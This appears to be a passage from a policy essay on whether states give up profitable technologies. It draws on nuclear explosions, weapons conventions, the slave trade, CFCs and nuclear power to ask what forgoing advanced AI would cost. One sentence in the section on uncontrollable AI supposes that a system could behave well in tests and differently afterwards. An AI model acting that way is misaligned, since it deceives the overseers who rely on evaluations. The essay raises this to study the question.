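The US Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* counts 27 nuclear tests, with 35 detonations, between December 1961 and May 1973. The Brookings Institution (1998) puts the programme's cost at $700 million. One test in 1962 moved 12 million tons of earth, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter from a 1989 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The most ambitious plan was a new sea-level canal across Central America, which would have required about 250 explosions and large evacuations. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was also an obstacle because, as Physics Today points out, it prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. In 1970 a presidential commission recommended digging any new canal by conventional means.

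Using nuclear explosions to extract natural gas looked more promising. An explosion deep underground cracks the surrounding rock and lets trapped gas flow out. The first test, Gasbuggy, in New Mexico in 1967, raised production to six to eight times the previous rate, but the quality of the gas was disappointing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. The gas also contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. By 1974 the three gas tests and related work had cost about $82 million. According to an estimate in the Department of Energy's history, 25 years of production would recover only 15% to 40% of that. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with pressurised fluid.

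Early experiments rarely pay for themselves, so this estimate doesn't prove that a mature industry would have lost money. Nordyke (1998), a former director at Livermore, gives public opposition more weight in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*. He writes that the gas would have exposed the public to less than 1% of natural background radiation, but that Americans would not accept any radioactivity in a product. A viable business would also have needed to blast hundreds of wells over several decades, which daunted the companies involved. The programme wound down between 1975 and 1977, though no treaty required it to stop.

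The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for some 13 uses. More than half created storage caverns in salt or sent seismic waves through the ground so that geologists could map the deep rock. In 1966, Soviet engineers used an explosion to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for nearly three years. Unlike the Americans, the Soviets used some of these methods routinely, so the technology had at least some practical value to them, though how much is hard to say because Soviet ministries did not have to justify the explosions at market prices. Other countries make caverns by dissolving the salt with water, and map rock with ordinary explosives or vibrating trucks. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ended the programme in 1989 as part of a halt to all nuclear testing.

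When diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, many governments still expected peaceful nuclear explosions to become valuable. The treaty banned non-nuclear members from making the devices, but Article V promised them the benefits. A nuclear power would carry out the explosion for them and charge as little as possible, leaving out the cost of research. The negotiators evidently thought that countries might not join if they had to give up a large gain, so they offered to share it. Nordyke mentions joint studies of a canal through southern Thailand and a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression in Egypt. Neither project went ahead, and no nuclear power ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V.

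India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. According to Asterisk, the test alarmed the nuclear exporters, who drew up a list of equipment they would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections and formed the club now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

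In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission kept Plowshare, its programme for civilian nuclear explosions, secret because a device for digging canals was so similar in design to a weapon. A year later the chief Soviet delegate at a conference in Geneva called the programme a cover for weapons tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. China held out for a civilian exception until a few months before negotiations ended, then accepted a clause that lets members reconsider the matter later. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the ban takes effect only when the treaty enters into force, and several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Still, nobody has set off a civilian nuclear explosion since 1988.

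States gave up little when negotiators banned peaceful nuclear explosions in 1996, because so few people still wanted them. The American programme had ended about twenty years earlier and the Soviet one seven years earlier. Peaceful nuclear explosions are therefore a poor example of states sacrificing a lucrative technology, although they would have looked like a good one in 1960. They are more useful as an example of negotiators banning both civilian and military devices because inspectors could not tell them apart.

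### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because no government would have agreed to ban every chemical that can kill. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and factories now use it in bulk to make plastics. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use.

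Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules to guide inspections. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, and a country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. Companies that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals must declare them and may receive inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Syria therefore broke the convention when its forces dropped chlorine,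 which is unlisted, on towns.

Chemical companies accepted these inspections and helped to design them. They hosted trial visits and pressed for rules that let a plant manager hide equipment unrelated to the inspection. In their essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the industry's support partly to its fear of exclusion. The convention restricts trade with countries that stay out, and American companies stood to lose $600 million a year if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect.

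The $600 million figure is the estimated cost of staying outside the convention. The ban itself cost the industry very little, because companies earned almost nothing from nerve gas and kept all their other products. The trade rules then gave companies a commercial reason to support the ban, much as the nuclear suppliers' conditions gave South Korea a reason to drop its French plant.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some governments have cheated, most notably Syria, and Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In both cases suspicion falls on state laboratories and armed forces, not on commercial factories diverting their products, so the separation between civilian chemical production and weapons has held better than the ban as a whole.

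### The failure to verify the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, prohibiting germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that also made vaccines and other civilian products.

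Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, and allowed for visits and for investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put its biological defences and its companies' secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system.

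American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout. A visitor could in principle use a swab to carry away a usable sample of a microbe that a firm had spent years developing. The companies had also seen what visits might involve when Russian inspectors toured Pfizer sites in 1994, under an agreement meant to settle doubts about the Soviet programme. Chemical inspectors can test for a few known compounds, but a fermentation tank that makes vaccine one month can grow anthrax the next and leave little trace after cleaning. Biological inspections would therefore have been riskier for companies than chemical ones, and less informative for governments.

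Commercial secrecy alone was probably not enough to kill the protocol. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also have large drug industries, but their governments were willing to continue negotiating. The United States had military secrets to protect as well. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more potent form of anthrax, work they justified as defensive. The drug industry's influence was partly indirect, because its lobbying had helped to narrow the proposed visits, which made it easier for American officials to argue that visits would catch nobody.

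The ban itself cost the biotechnology industry nothing, but the industry's commercial value helped to prevent effective enforcement. Companies feared losses from the inspections that would have shown whether other countries were obeying the ban, whereas the economic objection to a ban usually concerns the income a state would lose by obeying it.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe published a general explanation of why some of these arrangements work better than others. They argue that an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn unrelated secrets. This is harder when a technology's military uses are difficult to tell from its civilian ones, because inspectors must look more closely. It is also harder when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, because inspectors would see more that has nothing to do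 with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships between the world wars: agreements without inspectors in shipyards |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreement with close inspection | Satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets as their design changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. The two countries could now tell them apart by satellite, and they agreed to missile limits that did not require inspectors.

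Satellites became harder to classify as military or civilian. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Closer inspection might have settled such disputes, but by the 1980s armies and businesses relied on satellites so heavily that Washington considered the disclosure inspections would require too dangerous. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of ambiguous use and heavy reliance the "dead zone" for arms control.

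Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, counting some more than once because their features changed over time. Five fell in the dead zone, and of those only biotechnology has a treaty. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the theory because it lacks verification. That is fair, but it means the theory is better at predicting whether states can check a ban than whether they will agree to one. They also classified the technologies themselves. Some of the failures to agree on limits may have simpler causes, since governments that find drones and cyber weapons very useful may not want limits at all.

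Chemistry is the most informative case for the economic objection. Chemicals are essential to almost every industry, but chemical weapons had only a minor role in most armies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore group chemical technology with nuclear material as difficult but not hopeless to monitor. They assume that governments worry more about military secrets than commercial ones. If they are right, great economic value does not by itself prevent a verified ban. Such a ban is hardest for technologies that the armed forces also use for almost everything.

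### Where AI fits

In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone. The software that organises a company's deliveries can also direct a swarm of military drones, and the two uses look the same from outside. Inspectors would probably need to examine the algorithms, the training data and how a government used the system. Inspectors with full access to a country's AI could learn a great deal about its armed forces, whereas IAEA inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed.

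Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise. Members could require military systems to carry a hidden digital mark, run on separate hardware, or keep records that explain their decisions. Companies might join to sell to governments, or because they feared exclusion, as the chemical industry did. They add that the plan would fail if the first country to build a human-level general AI gained an overwhelming advantage, because the temptation to cheat would be too strong.

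Such a cartel would deal with AI in weapons, but it would not stop a company from building a civilian system beyond the company's control, which is the main concern of those who want a ban on superintelligence. Asterisk likewise argues, in discussing the nuclear comparison, that separating military from peaceful uses is not the main problem with AI, because a powerful civilian system could be just as dangerous.

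A ban on uncontrollable systems would therefore avoid part of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A treaty limit on the computation used to train any one system would apply equally to an army and a software company, and inspectors would not need to know what the system was for. They would still need to find the data centres and check how the owners were using the chips. That would reveal some secrets, though probably fewer than reading the code.

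Letting states keep all of AI's commercial uses would not remove their military motive for developing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The United States gave up germ weapons, and later chemical ones, while keeping a nuclear arsenal. Governments may see no such substitute for the most advanced AI.

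A treaty on uncontrollable AI would also have to separate systems by a property that nobody may be able to measure in time. The weapons treaties do not have this problem, because they separate uses of a technology that experts already understand. Chemists know that sarin is lethal before a factory makes any, and physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Developers may not know whether an AI system is controllable until they have built it, and perhaps not even then, since a system could behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

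Negotiators could instead limit something measurable, as the draft treaties on superintelligence do with computing power. But a cautious limit would also catch safe systems. Suppose that companies plan ten very large systems, that each would earn 10 billion a year, and that two would turn out to be uncontrollable. Unless inspectors could identify those two beforehand, a ban would have to cover all ten, and the world would forgo 80 billion a year from the eight safe ones. The test ban also covers peaceful nuclear explosions, but they were worth very little by then. With AI, the cost of a ban would depend heavily on how early and how reliably developers could recognise an uncontrollable system.

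## Have societies given up technologies that were profitable or promised to be?

Cases where a society gave up a technology that made money, or that people expected to make money, would be better evidence of what governments do when restraint is expensive.

### Estimates of the value forgone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collects such cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It uses the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not soon affect the person deciding. These concerns include ethical objections and risks to distant people. The definition is stricter than the debate about AI requires, because a government that built an uncontrollable AI system would itself be in danger.

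The group has investigated three cases and put a rough value on each.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet with reflective particles) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines (infecting volunteers on purpose) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

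Each range spans a factor of ten. The trillions are benefits to the whole world, which no single government or company could have collected. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it is unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

Geoengineering illustrates the problem. Aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, at a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the net gain to a large country acting alone at around $10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the highest estimate for the whole world. Scientists published little on the subject until a prominent colleague broke the taboo in 2006, and opponents stopped both of the outdoor experiments that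 researchers attempted between 2010 and 2023. Governments won't use the method without evidence that it is safe, and researchers can't gather much of that evidence without experiments. But most of the damage from warming is still to come, so nobody has yet had to give up a great deal by holding back. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present such methods as a possible emergency remedy.

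The estimate for vaccine trials is even less certain. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that challenge trials would have brought Covid-19 vaccines to approval one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes researchers who doubt that the trials were needed, since so many people were catching the disease that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants could go ahead. Vaccine makers also had little to gain from speed, because demand would still be there a few months later. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022), a history of the three main attempts to set up such trials, describes the risk to healthy volunteers as "not low", so ethics committees also had a non-financial reason to hesitate.

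### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the clearest case of a state giving up a very profitable business, although the trade was a way of obtaining labour rather than a technology. British ships carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, and sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4% of national income. Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807 and freed the slaves in the West Indian colonies in the 1830s. Britain also used its navy and diplomats to stop other countries' slave ships until 1867.

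Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. The patrols, courts and diplomacy came to only 0.05%. Most of the rest was forgone gain, including lost business in slave trading and its supplies (0.55%) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54%). The estimate is rough. The listed items add up to 1.95%, but the stated total is 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total to avoid double counting. The estimate also depends on how much slave trading and sugar growing Britain would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

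Taxpayers, merchants, shippers and sugar buyers all bore part of the loss from abolition. The slave owners received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Slave labour had no good substitute, because free workers in the West Indies produced sugar less efficiently than slaves did elsewhere. For eleven years, import duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers more than £5 million extra a year. Parliament gave up this protection in 1846, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply.

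Rivals took much of the business that Britain abandoned. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had dropped to 15%. Abolitionists had predicted that other countries would soon follow Britain's example, but most did not. Britain's patrols off West Africa also damaged relations with France and caused a war scare with the United States in 1841. Britain still roughly tripled the patrols between the early 1830s and the late 1840s, contrary to the usual argument about AI that a country will give up its restraint when it sees rivals profit from it.

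Kaufmann and Pape explain this mainly by domestic politics. The movement's core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who thought God would punish England for slavery and other national sins. From the 1830s the two main parties were so evenly matched that these voters could decide which governed, and in 1841 they helped bring down a government that wanted to cut the duties on foreign sugar. Gwee and Tan, as described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), likewise find that ideology was the main factor in the parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols.

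The West Indian colonies were producing more sugar than ever in 1805, contrary to the historian Eric Williams's argument that sugar slavery was already in decline and that ending it suited British capitalism. If Williams were right, Britain would have given up little, but Kaufmann and Pape regard his view as discredited. A group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

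So a state can accept a large economic loss for decades, which contradicts the second premise of the economic objection if that premise is meant as a universal rule. But this may be very rare. Kaufmann and Pape looked for other moral campaigns abroad that were as expensive and found no clear case.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were a growing business. DuPont, the largest producer, said that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

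The first restrictions on CFCs cost the public little, but they hurt American producers. American consumers bought fewer spray cans, and the government banned most of the remaining CFC sprays in 1978. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) estimates that American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result. European governments declined to follow, partly because industry warned of job losses, and European producers overtook the Americans.

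DuPont had identified substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs were legal, so it stopped funding the research. Its position changed in 1986, after British scientists found a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The company expected strict American rules, and its ordinary CFCs were earning little. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. An international limit would create a market for them that DuPont could not have created alone.

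The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 its members agreed to end production. The losers included small producers in developing countries, who could not make the substitutes, and businesses whose equipment ran on CFCs. Richer members set up a fund to help developing countries switch. Few consumers noticed the price increase, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

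Predictions of the total cost differed. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put it at about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), written for a think tank that campaigns against regulation, forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American cooling equipment alone. The lower American figure was about 0.03% of national income, roughly a fiftieth of the share that Britain lost over the slave trade. Even Lieberman's highest figure, averaged over the ten years, was under 0.2%.

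The United States also expected to gain much more than it spent. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) argues that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for Americans even if no other country had joined, because ozone loss would have caused millions of deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein says this is why the United States supported the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which seemed to cost it more than it would gain. A reply on Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog (2012) objects that no such calculation brought about the cuts. The dates offer some support for this objection, since the United States had banned CFC sprays nine years before White House economists compared the costs and benefits of a treaty. But Sunstein's comparison still helps explain why a sceptical Reagan administration agreed to go further.

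The ban has lasted for more than thirty years. Every country has joined, and Sunstein puts the fall in emissions at more than 95%. There has been some cheating. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell again. The ban involved little sacrifice, unlike ending the slave trade, but it shows that a profitable industry can accept a ban and even lobby for it if its largest companies expect to profit from the replacement.

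### Nuclear power

Only some countries have restrained their use of nuclear power. France generates about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italy closed its last one in 1990 and Germany did so in 2023. The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Of the American reactors begun after 1978, only two, both at Vogtle in Georgia, have been completed.

The nuclear case study in the same series, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates what this cost the United States. It assumes that under different rules American companies could have built reactors about as cheaply as South Korean companies, making nuclear electricity $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour than coal. If a fifth of the country's supply, about 800 million megawatt-hours, moved from coal to nuclear power, Americans would save $16 billion a year. The saving almost disappears when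 nuclear power is compared with natural gas instead. Gas replaced much of America's coal after 2010, so the true loss of income was probably well below $16 billion, which is itself only about 0.06% of national income.

The loss of life was more serious. AI Impacts estimates that air pollution from coal plants producing that much electricity kills about 20,000 people a year, compared with about 20 for nuclear power. It also cites research finding that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion in operating expenses and 1,100 deaths each year. The public bears most of this harm, and power companies' accounts do not include it, which may be why governments tolerated it.

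It is also doubtful that the United States renounced nuclear power. Congress never decided to stop building reactors. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those of the 1960s. Germany and Italy, by contrast, made open political decisions to give up nuclear power after accidents abroad. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima.

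Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* gives a simpler explanation, that nuclear power never became much cheaper while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. AI Impacts in effect replies that reactors stayed expensive partly because companies built few of them and learned little. Both explanations can be true. Construction costs have risen in most countries since 1970, so American regulators cannot be the whole explanation. But costs did not rise in South Korea, so the increase was avoidable.

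Some of this restraint has weakened, though Germany has not reopened its plants. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government drafted a law to allow reactors again. The World Bank ended its ban on financing reactors in June 2025, according to Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost to Industry*. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had closed in 2019. Doing without nuclear power had become more expensive, because gas prices rose in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine and American demand for electricity was growing again.

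### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by a similar method by 2018. Companies sell cloned dogs and horses. Yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it.

Societies have only partly given up heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Researchers still edit human embryos in the laboratory and use gene editing to treat patients. In 2025 several American start-ups began raising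 money to develop embryo editing for parents, which suggests that the restraint may not last.

There is no good estimate of the income at stake. Clinics and their investors forgo some revenue, but the few couples who cannot have a healthy biological child in any other way probably lose the most. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Cloning has no exact substitute, but few people seem to want it. It would also be dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

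### Substitutes and slow payoffs

Barnett and colleagues respond to two of these cases with their points about substitutes and slow benefits. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. The paper calls human cloning a "genuine counterexample", but adds that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

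The reply about nuclear power is largely right. The fuels that replaced it killed many more people but supplied electricity at a similar price. The reply also fits the reversals, which came as the alternatives grew more expensive.

The reply that CFCs had good substitutes holds only for the later years. In the early 1980s no replacement could compete on price, and DuPont had given up looking for one. Once companies expected a ban, they invested hundreds of millions of dollars in substitutes. So the lack of a good substitute at the start does not prove that restraint will fail, because a credible ban can give companies a reason to develop one. It would be harder to develop a substitute for a technology that is useful in almost every kind of work.

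The point about slow payoffs explains why no government has raced to clone its citizens, since it would have to wait twenty years for the clones to grow up. It is less convincing for private clinics, which would be paid straight away. Fertility clinics turned in vitro fertilisation into a large industry within a few decades of the first birth in 1978. Law, professional disgrace and the medical risks probably explain the absence of cloning clinics better than slow returns do.

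Only the slave trade clearly withstands both replies. The profits were immediate, and British planters had no equally cheap source of labour. Geoengineering would also withstand them in theory, since it would act within months or years and cost far less than cutting emissions, but no country has yet needed it badly enough for its restraint to be tested. Barnett and colleagues could still say that the slave trade never offered Britain the "overwhelming" advantage their general thesis requires. Although a loss of 1.8% of income is large for a moral cause, it is much smaller than the gains they expect from AI.

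Two of the four main cases involved rival great powers. Britain gave up slave trading while France and the United States could still profit from it, but no other navy could match Britain's after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, and the trade did not make its rivals much stronger in war. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the ozone treaty during the Cold War, and China joined in 1991. CFCs had some military uses, but no country expected to gain power over another by making more of them. By contrast, China and Russia kept building reactors while the United States had almost stopped. None of these cases shows great powers jointly giving up something that was both very profitable and important to their rivalry.

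### How many cases are missing?

If Maas is right that unbuilt technologies leave little evidence, lists of abandoned technologies understate how often people decide against building something. Maas's list includes a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled, radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

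A list of abandoned technologies is also biased in the opposite direction, because it will include many that were never worth much. AI Impacts' list of possible cases includes civilian nuclear explosions and airships, but better alternatives existed for nearly everything either could do. Governments had little use for a bomb as large as Teller's. Some of Maas's other examples, such as French hovertrains, seem to have been abandoned because of political infighting, with little sign that anyone was worried about the risks.

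Suppose inventors had 100 very valuable ideas, and societies pursued 80 and gave up 20. If records survive for all of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, a historian will find 5 cases of restraint among 85 ideas and conclude that societies gave up 6% of them, when the true figure is 20%. If the historian then mistakenly adds 15 abandoned ideas that were worthless, the list will have 20 cases of restraint out of 100. The two errors cancel in this example, but nobody knows how large either is in reality.

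Lists of successful restraint also leave out the failures. Barnett and colleagues mention Catholic monarchies that tried to control printing, a British ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They chose these examples to support their thesis, just as Maas chose his to challenge the idea that technology is inevitable. A fair count would start with predictions made at the time about which technologies would be valuable, then check what happened to each. Without such a count, the cases can show that costly restraint is possible but not how likely it is.

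### When has costly restraint lasted?

Societies have found it easier to give up something profitable when the people who stood to lose were weak, few or compensated. West Indian planters had lost most of their political influence by 1833, when Parliament voted to abolish slavery, and Parliament still paid them. The ozone treaty offered the biggest chemical companies a new market for CFC substitutes and developing countries a fund to help them replace CFCs. In the early 1980s, by contrast, Britain's powerful CFC producers expected only losses from restrictions, and the British government resisted restrictions for years.

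Costly restraint has also lasted longer when the people deciding did not share in the profits. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed for approving something that goes badly but get little credit for approving something useful. The same is true of the ethics boards that review medical trials. This makes them overcautious about some good technologies, but also hard to tempt with money. In Victorian Britain, voters who cared more about slavery than about the price of sugar had a similar effect, but only because the parties needed their votes.

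Timing also matters. Cloning and geoengineering had no large industry to defend them when scientists and governments turned against them, and scientists who disapproved could discourage a small field of research. AI Impacts doubts that this would work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Slave trading and CFCs were established businesses. Ending the slave trade took decades of campaigning, and ending the use of CFCs took a frightening discovery and a replacement that companies could sell.

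The cost of giving up a technology also has to stay bearable. The ozone ban became easier to keep as manufacturers found cheaper ways to comply, and many electronics companies stopped needing CFC-like cleaning fluids. Rising energy prices made nuclear restraint harder to maintain. Giving up a technology that improves every year, and that other countries keep using, would become more expensive over time.

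All of these efforts could also succeed while some people broke or ignored the rules. Slave ships still carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, and Britain's campaign continued until the trade ended. The ozone layer could recover despite some illegal production, and a country that fears reactors is somewhat safer with two than with four. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, a ban on AI that worked only as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

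## How much would a country lose by forgoing the most advanced AI?

Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year, and no state in the other cases clearly accepted a larger loss. Estimates of what a country would lose by forgoing advanced AI range from far less than that to many times more. Economists disagree about how useful AI will become, and the loss also depends on whether a country gives up its existing systems or only more advanced ones.

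### What AI earns now

By late 2026 the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were selling AI services at a combined run rate of about $150 billion, which is what they would take in over a year if their recent sales continued. Anthropic accounted for $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026) and OpenAI for roughly $70 billion (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). In August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the total at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

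The combined sales equal about half a per cent of American GDP. This figure excludes the AI income of Google, Microsoft and others but includes sales to customers abroad. Sales are also a poor measure of forgone gain, because running the systems costs so much. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Those expenses included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made a modest operating profit. Most of the present gain from AI probably goes to its users. Business customers presumably gain more from the services than they pay for them. Most individual users pay nothing, and GDP statistics barely register the value of free services.

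### The investment boom

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to AI-related investment (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). If forgoing the most advanced AI meant losing all of that growth, the loss would be large.

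Most of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from measured growth as AI-related investment added. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the data-centre boom and found that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. With the rise in share prices included, which makes households spend more, the total effect was about 0.6%.

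Even the 0.6% mostly reflects spending on building AI, whereas the economic objection is about the gains from using it. A data centre under construction adds to GDP, but that spending is part of the cost of AI, like the physicists' salaries in a bomb programme. The forgone gain is what people would have done with the finished data centre. Furman leaves such productivity gains out of the simulation, and thinks the signs of them so far are small and debatable.

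If AI companies stopped building, some of the workers and materials they use could go to other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that cannot find construction workers because data centres have hired them, and notes that investment in other kinds of building has been falling since early 2025. Prices for computers and related equipment were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%. Hospitals and housing developers would benefit if AI companies stopped bidding against them.

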